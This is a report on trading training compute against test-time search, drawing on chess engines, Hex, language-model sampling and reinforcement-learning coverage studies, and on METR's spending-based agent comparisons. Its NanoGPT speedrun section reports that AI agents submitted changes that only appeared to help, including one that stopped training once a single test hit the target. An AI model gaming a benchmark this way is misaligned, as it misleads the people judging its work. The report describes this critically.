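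Braun's results also show that the amount of search a given improvement in the network can replace depends on how much search the program was using. The network had a rating of 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 rounds, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Suppose that more training raised the whole curve by 137 points. A program that had been using 100,000 rounds could then play equally well with 10,000, or nine-tenths less search. A program that had been using 1,000 rounds would still need about 500, or half as much search, because the curve is much steeper between 100 and 1,000 rounds.

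Ruoss and colleagues also built a chess player that never had a search program attached. They took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the transformer rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one.

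The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating was only 2,299 both against other programs on the site and in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. The version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data was rated 2,711 in that tournament. At a difference of 412 points, the transformer would score about 8.5 percent against Stockfish. Memorization alone can't explain the transformer's strength, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

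Playing without a search program still takes computation. The largest transformer does roughly 1.3 trillion FLOPs to choose a move, assuming about 30 legal moves and 79 input tokens for each.

Some of the missing search may take place inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested Leela's network on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. The researchers altered the network's internal activity on the square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply. This typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50 percent to 13 percent would. A simple classifier could also read that later move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces as far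 as the seventh ply, and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. This look-ahead is far from reliable. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 percent and preferred another move, apparently because it overrated a defensive resource. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) likewise argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. These experiments identify future moves that affect the network's choice, but they don't provide a number of positions to add to a node count.

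### Exchange rates for language models

Language models have no equivalent of the Hex experiment, in which one researcher varied training and search over a wide range and measured results on a single scale. The best-known early estimates come from Villalobos and Atkinson, who collected evidence in 2023 on several ways to exchange training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results. The table gives the largest exchange for each technique, converted from orders of magnitude into multiples.

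| Technique | Change in training compute | Opposite change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters that contribute little) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times |

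As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Repeated sampling allows much larger savings in training when checking answers takes little compute, but each tenfold saving requires a hundredfold increase in inference. For tree search, the amount of compute that can be traded drops suddenly to almost nothing as a program approaches perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson had no figures for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This technique has since become the main way that language models use extra inference compute.

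A developer who expects to draw many samples can also prepare by training a smaller model on more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* sets separate compute budgets for training and sampling. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk FLOPs per token. With both budgets fixed, a smaller model allows more training tokens and more samples.

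Suppose the training budget is 10²¹ FLOPs and the inference budget is 140 billion FLOPs per token, enough for one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model. A common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, the training budget produces a 2.9-billion-parameter model, and the inference budget covers 24 samples from it. At 200 tokens per parameter, the model has 0.9 billion parameters, and the inference budget covers 77 samples.

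The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Across eight tasks, they found that the best models for repeated sampling were far smaller, and trained on far more data per parameter, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They confirmed this by training new models in the range their formulas recommended. Two systems can therefore use the same training and inference compute and still perform differently. The comparison measures coverage, so it assumes a perfect selector, and it has not been extended to large models.

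Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at much larger models. Some proposals for regulating AI would restrict training runs above a certain amount of compute. These restrictions would be much less effective if developers could make up for less training compute by using more at test time. Ruiloba Portilla took published benchmark scores, grouped the models by estimated training compute, and averaged the ten best scores within each range of output tokens.

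On GPQA's science questions, one group reached a score of 70 percent with 111,300 output tokens. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude. (The 1.4 may be a slip for a factor of 14.)

A factor of 14 is close to the 15 that Jones found in Hex, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The comparison is observational, so models in different groups also differ in design, training data and release date, and newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens. Each group covers a threefold range of training compute, so the true difference in compute between the two groups could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 times. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because developers don't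 publish them.

The result also depends on whether we count tokens or FLOPs. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute would be about three times larger, so each token would take about three times as many FLOPs. The model with less training would then need 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as many FLOPs.

Ruiloba Portilla compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which removes some of these differences. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while talking to customers, the smaller model gained more.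 Extra tokens therefore seem to substitute reasonably well for training on some tasks and poorly on others, although each of these gains was estimated from only two settings of reasoning effort.

### When more inference stops helping

Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*. In Hex, that range runs from a one-node search to the point where a larger tree no longer makes the network stronger. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores on most benchmarks levelled off as models used more tokens, and that the models using the most tokens usually did not have the highest scores.

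In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) measured such a limit precisely in a less common kind of language model. Parcae passes its internal activity through the same block of layers several times before it produces the next token. Each pass, or loop, adds computation without adding parameters, so an experimenter can increase test-time compute by running more loops.

During training, the number of loops varied around an average, μ. Prairie and colleagues then tested the models with different numbers of loops, T, and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The results closely followed the formula

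loss = floor + Z · e^(−zT/μ)

where Z and z are constants. The floor depends on the size of the looped model, the amount of training data and the average number of loops in training. More loops at test time shrink only the second term.

One model with 140 million parameters, trained with an average of eight loops, had a loss of 3.28 with one loop at test time, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. In larger models too, the gains levelled off near the number of loops used in training. Lowering the loss below the level where it flattens takes more training, however many loops are run at test time.

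The limit is this sharp partly because each loop reworks the same text and brings in nothing new. By contrast, a tree search in chess or Hex applies the rules of the game to reach new positions, and running a program against tests gives a language model new information. Prairie and colleagues tested only models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and they measured the limit in text prediction, not problem solving.

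For repeated sampling, the existence of a ceiling depends on which formula one believes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* fits its data in two ways. The first predicts the average negative logarithm of each question's pass@k, using

E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c

where the capital letters E, A, B and G and the exponents are constants. Drawing more samples shrinks only the last term, so the first three form a floor set by training, much as in Parcae. The second uses a beta distribution of success rates, under which coverage approaches 100 percent as k grows. Both formulas recommend small models with a lot of training data, but they disagree about what an unlimited number of samples could achieve.

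### Why adding the training compute doesn't fix the count

Adding all of a system's training FLOPs to the test-time count for each query, to reflect what the system learned beforehand, would hide the differences in search that the count is meant to measure. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, while generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹³. Generating 10,000 such answers takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷, less than a millionth of the training compute. With training included, one answer and the best of 10,000 therefore have practically the same total.

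Training contributes to all the queries a model answers, so it seems fairer to divide the training compute equally among them. If the model answers a billion queries, each query's share is about 45 times the compute used to answer it. If it answers a trillion, the share is less than 5 percent of that compute. The share changes with the number of other queries, even though the model and its answer stay the same. An equal split is also not obviously right, since the answer to a chess question probably depends little on most of the training text.

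The expected number of queries also affects how much compute a sensible developer uses for each one. Epoch AI considers a developer who can save α orders of magnitude of inference by spending β more orders of magnitude on training. Total compute is lowest when training takes a share of

α / (α + β)

and inference over all queries takes the rest. At an even exchange rate, each gets half. At the Hex rate, training gets about 54 percent, and at a rate of a hundredfold for tenfold, it gets two-thirds. Epoch AI gives an example with an even rate, in which a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. Using ten times more training and ten times less inference gives equally good answers for 20 units instead of 101.

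If two developers want equally good answers and face the same even exchange rate, but one expects a million queries and the other 100 million, the second minimizes total compute by using ten times as much as the first on training and a tenth as much on each query. Someone who compared their test-time compute per query would conclude that the first system optimizes ten times as hard, even though the gap comes from the number of queries each developer expects.

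Comparing training with search also requires deciding which computation counts as training. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built learned from estimates that took Stockfish 8,864 days to compute, which a count of the FLOPs used to adjust the transformer's parameters would omit. Stockfish's evaluation network had in turn learned from an earlier version of Stockfish, which relied on rules that human chess players had worked out. Other programs and people had therefore already done some of the search that the transformer does without.

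## How can search effort be compared across different systems?

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, so ranking the two programs by how much they searched would put the loser first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported DeepMind's first match between them, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported the rematch.

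| | First match | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish, positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash | 44 processor cores, 32 GB hash |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
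| AlphaZero's lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |

(TPUs are Google's chips for running neural networks. The hash is the memory where Stockfish stores positions it has already analysed.)

AlphaZero runs a deep neural network on every position, while the Stockfish of the time added up weighted features that people had designed. The network is much slower, but it steers the search towards promising lines. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search also helps because it averages the network's errors over many positions, so they tend to cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the root.

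Critics called the first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish unfair. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and chess master, who objected that AlphaZero had far more processing power. In a comment that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, complained that the Stockfish version was a year old, its hash table was too small, and the fixed minute per move made its time management useless. In Klein's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (2017), the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that Stockfish needed its usual library of openings, though he didn't think it would have won with one.

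The rematch dealt with most of these complaints. DeepMind also played a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening library, and AlphaZero beat both. But the two programs could not run on equal hardware, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network needs them or something similar. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) compared each TPU to a $1,200 graphics card. Testers could match the programs on hardware price or on electricity use, and the result might depend on which they chose.

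Games with unequal thinking time provide a better measure. AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had thirty times as long. The break-even point lies between those ratios, where one position examined by AlphaZero was worth between 10,000 and 30,000 examined by Stockfish. That rate holds only for long games, since AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time in the 2017 tests.

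### Newer chess programs on older computers

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how little hardware a modern chess program needs to match an old champion. To imitate slower computers, Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search. Stockfish matched Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at a speed Hippke equated with that of a 1994 desktop PC. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

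Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used measured search speeds on old machines instead of general processor ratings, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006. The dates are rough because the match between search speed and year could be off by a factor of a few.

The follow-up also shows how Stockfish 8's rating depends on the number of positions it searches per move:

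| Positions per move | Elo | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 335 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 86 |
| 546,100 | 3,097 | 67 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 28 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 14 |

Interpolating between the measured points gives an estimate that Stockfish 8 must search about 83,000 positions per move to match Kasparov, if ratings for programs and people are on the same scale. Even within this one program, doubling the number of positions searched can add over 300 rating points or hardly any.

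In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish directly. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Hippke tried only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. An attempt with a much older program, Rebel 6, failed because Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games. That result puts the gap above about 1,000 Elo points but sets no upper limit.

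The comparison also depends on the type of computer. On an ordinary processor from the 1990s, Leela Chess Zero, which works much like AlphaZero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, so AlphaZero's large advantage per position does not carry over to every machine.

### Equivalent budgets

The time-odds games and Hippke's factor of 32 both start from a result and work back to the effort. The general method is to choose a reference system, measure its results at many budgets, and find where it matches the system of interest. If R(b) is the reference system's score with budget b, and r is the score to match, then

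equivalent budget = the smallest b for which R(b) ≥ r

A compute-equivalent gain is the compute a reference system would need to match another system's performance, divided by the compute it originally used. The exchange rate Jones measured in Hex is similar, but it expresses the value of extra training in terms of test-time compute.

Search effort in language models can be measured in samples. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a problem set with one try per problem after training, while its base model needs 32 tries per problem to solve as many. By this measure, one sample from the trained model is equivalent to 32 from the base model on that set.

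This figure assumes a perfect selector, which picks out a correct answer whenever the base model produces one. If the answer were instead chosen by majority vote and accuracy levelled off at 45 percent, no number of samples would be enough to match the trained model. Converting samples to compute can also change the comparison. If the trained model's answers are eight times as long, 32 base samples use about as much compute as four of its answers.

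The equivalent amount of search also depends heavily on the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, so a modest improvement in single steps can make long problems solvable. For example, if training raises the success rate on each step from 70 to 90 percent, the chance of getting ten independent steps all right rises from about 3 to 35 percent.

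| Steps in the problem | Base model, one try | Trained model, one try | Base samples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 2 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 35% | 15 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 12% | about 160 |
| 40 | 0.00006% | 1.5% | about 23,000 |

The same training is worth 2 samples or 23,000, depending on the length of the problem.

### What reinforcement learning is worth in samples

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured coverage curves for models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training uses a program to check a model's answers and makes correct answers more likely. The researchers tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using the same pass@k estimator as Brown and colleagues.

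The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model had about 9 percentage points higher coverage than its trained version at 128 samples. In another experiment, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while coverage with 256 samples fell.

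The value of this training therefore changes along the curve, so a single multiplier can't describe it. If the two curves cross at 100 samples, one trained sample may be worth several base samples, but 100 trained samples are worth exactly 100 base samples, and 1,000 trained samples are worth fewer than 1,000 base samples.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' coverage, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though guessing seldom passes a full set of tests.

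A model distilled from a stronger one, meaning trained on the stronger model's written reasoning, covered more problems than its base model at every number of samples tested, so their coverage curves did not cross in that range. One sample from the distilled model may still equal some number of base samples, but no number of base samples tested matched the distilled model's coverage at the largest sample count. The equivalent number of base samples at that point is undefined, or at least unknown.

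### Does the crossing mean that training added nothing?

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but adds no new reasoning. Several papers from 2026 dispute or narrow this conclusion.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, including some from a benchmark outside the training data, while the model lost the ability to solve other problems. Total coverage can thus fall even as a model gains new abilities. Part of the apparent gain may be chance, because a problem that the base model solves on average once in 1,000 tries has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 tries and a 23 percent chance of being solved in the next 256. Training only on problems that the base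 model had failed in all eight tries also raised coverage above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

Training struggles with such problems because an answer that never earns a reward provides nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of problems can supply the missing signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. Training may settle on a wrong approach to these problems before it finds the rare right one.

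*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical model in which a system has a fixed set of strategies and training shifts probability towards the ones that succeed most often. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, every gain in single-try accuracy must make some problem harder to solve. If the strategies that solve the hardest problems all have below-average success rates, the curves must eventually cross; otherwise, they may never cross.

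Published results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fit both possibilities. On Omni-MATH's competition problems, the trained model led by 14.9 points with one sample, 10.4 with 16 and 3.0 with 64, then trailed by 0.8 with 256, a gap small enough to be noise. On MATH500, it stayed ahead up to 256 samples.

Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve, only trade one kind of success for another, follows largely from the assumption that each strategy's success rate is fixed. When a model becomes more reliable at single steps, as in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, its strategies improve as well as its choice among them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, reports a rough consensus that the outcome depends on how close the tasks are to the limit of the base model's ability. The same training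 method can therefore be equivalent to a finite number of base-model samples on one benchmark and to no finite number on another.

### METR's expenditure metrics

Samples are an awkward unit of search effort for agents that run experiments, use tools and work for days. In July 2026, METR described ways to compare agents by plotting their scores against the money, time or tokens they use.

| Metric | How it works | When it breaks down |
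|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | Give every agent the same budget and compare scores | The ranking may change at other budgets if scores are still rising |
| Expenditure at fixed score | Find the least each agent must spend to reach a target score | An agent that never reaches the target has no finite value |
| Returns to expenditure | Measure how much the score rises when spending grows by a given factor | No single number fits if the slope keeps changing |
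| Expenditure horizon | Find the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget | It has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves are nearly parallel |

These metrics can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose agent A scores 50 with $10 and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in spending, while agent B scores 40 with $10 and gains 15. A leads by 10 points at $10, they tie at $100, and B leads by 10 at $1,000. To reach a score of 50, A needs $10 and B needs about $46. To reach 70, A needs $100,000 and B needs $1,000.

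Comparing systems by their scores at a fixed budget works well when scores level off early, as they did on the medical questions in the AISI study, but it works badly on that study's hacking tasks. According to METR, even when agents beat people at every budget, an evaluator can still compare the budget each needs to reach the same score.

### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes.

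To estimate how much people achieve per dollar, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and saved 9.8 percent of training time in total, which is roughly 14 hours of work per 1 percent saved. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every recent improvement, and corrected its figures upwards because it had underestimated the contributors' hours. The result was about 16 hours per 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

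Six AI models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to about $10,000 each for model use and experiments. METR puts their expenditure horizons at $0 to $3,000 in its summary, and at up to $3,300 in the detailed results. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. After spending $3,300, it had gained about 1.3 percent, roughly what a person would gain for the same money. With larger budgets, a person would do better.

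Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. Training times vary from run to run, and each agent's record kept its best score so far. With noisy scores, such a record looks better the more the agent searches, even if the agent has improved nothing.

Some of the gains that survived were still of limited use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer rejected, for example, a change that stopped training as soon as one test reached the target.

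The horizons depend strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, the ranking of the two models reverses. The $14,400 is more than METR planned to spend on a run, so METR probably assumed that the agent would have found nothing further. METR's estimate also leaves out the earlier research that contributors drew on. Including it would raise the human cost and lengthen the horizons. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, so a better setup would let them reach the same speedup for less. METR thinks such savings would hardly change the horizons.

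### A worked report

A hypothetical system repairs software bugs using a language model with 10 billion parameters. For each bug, the model writes 16 possible fixes independently, using 20,000 tokens for each. The system runs the project's own tests on them and submits the first fix that passes. An evaluator gives the system 400 bugs and judges the submitted fixes with a stricter set of tests that the system has no access to. The evaluator then repeats the trial with different numbers of fixes per bug.

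| Attempts | FLOPs per bug | At least one correct fix | Submitted fix correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 46% | 44% |
| 16 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 59% | 50% |
| 64 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 69% | 50% |

A report that lets others compare this system fairly would include five things:

1. The reference policy is the same model with one attempt, the same instructions and the same sampling settings, and it repairs 30 percent of the bugs. Without this figure, a reader might credit the search with the whole 50 percent, when the model's training accounts for most of it.

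2. The selector is the project's own set of tests, which accepts every correct fix and 10 percent of wrong ones. A reader who saw only the coverage of 59 percent would overestimate what the system delivers. The error rate also explains why coverage keeps rising after 16 attempts while the share of correct submissions does not.

3. The budget curve is the table above. From a single score at 16 attempts, a reader might expect four times as much compute to help, or suppose that a rival with only 4 attempts must be far behind. The FLOPs allow comparison with models of other sizes, though they leave out attention and the cost of running the tests.

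4. All 16 attempts run in parallel, and each is one chain of 20,000 tokens. If an attempt takes 10 minutes, 16 copies of the model finish in 10 minutes and a single copy needs 160. A reader who saw only the total of 320,000 tokens might assume that one chain of that length would do equally well, which this trial did not test.

5. The result is that 50 percent of the submitted fixes are correct, with a margin of error of about 5 points, as judged by the hidden tests. The margin keeps a reader from treating a rival's 52 percent as a clear win. The hidden tests matter even more, because the system would have scored 92 percent on the tests it used to choose its fixes.
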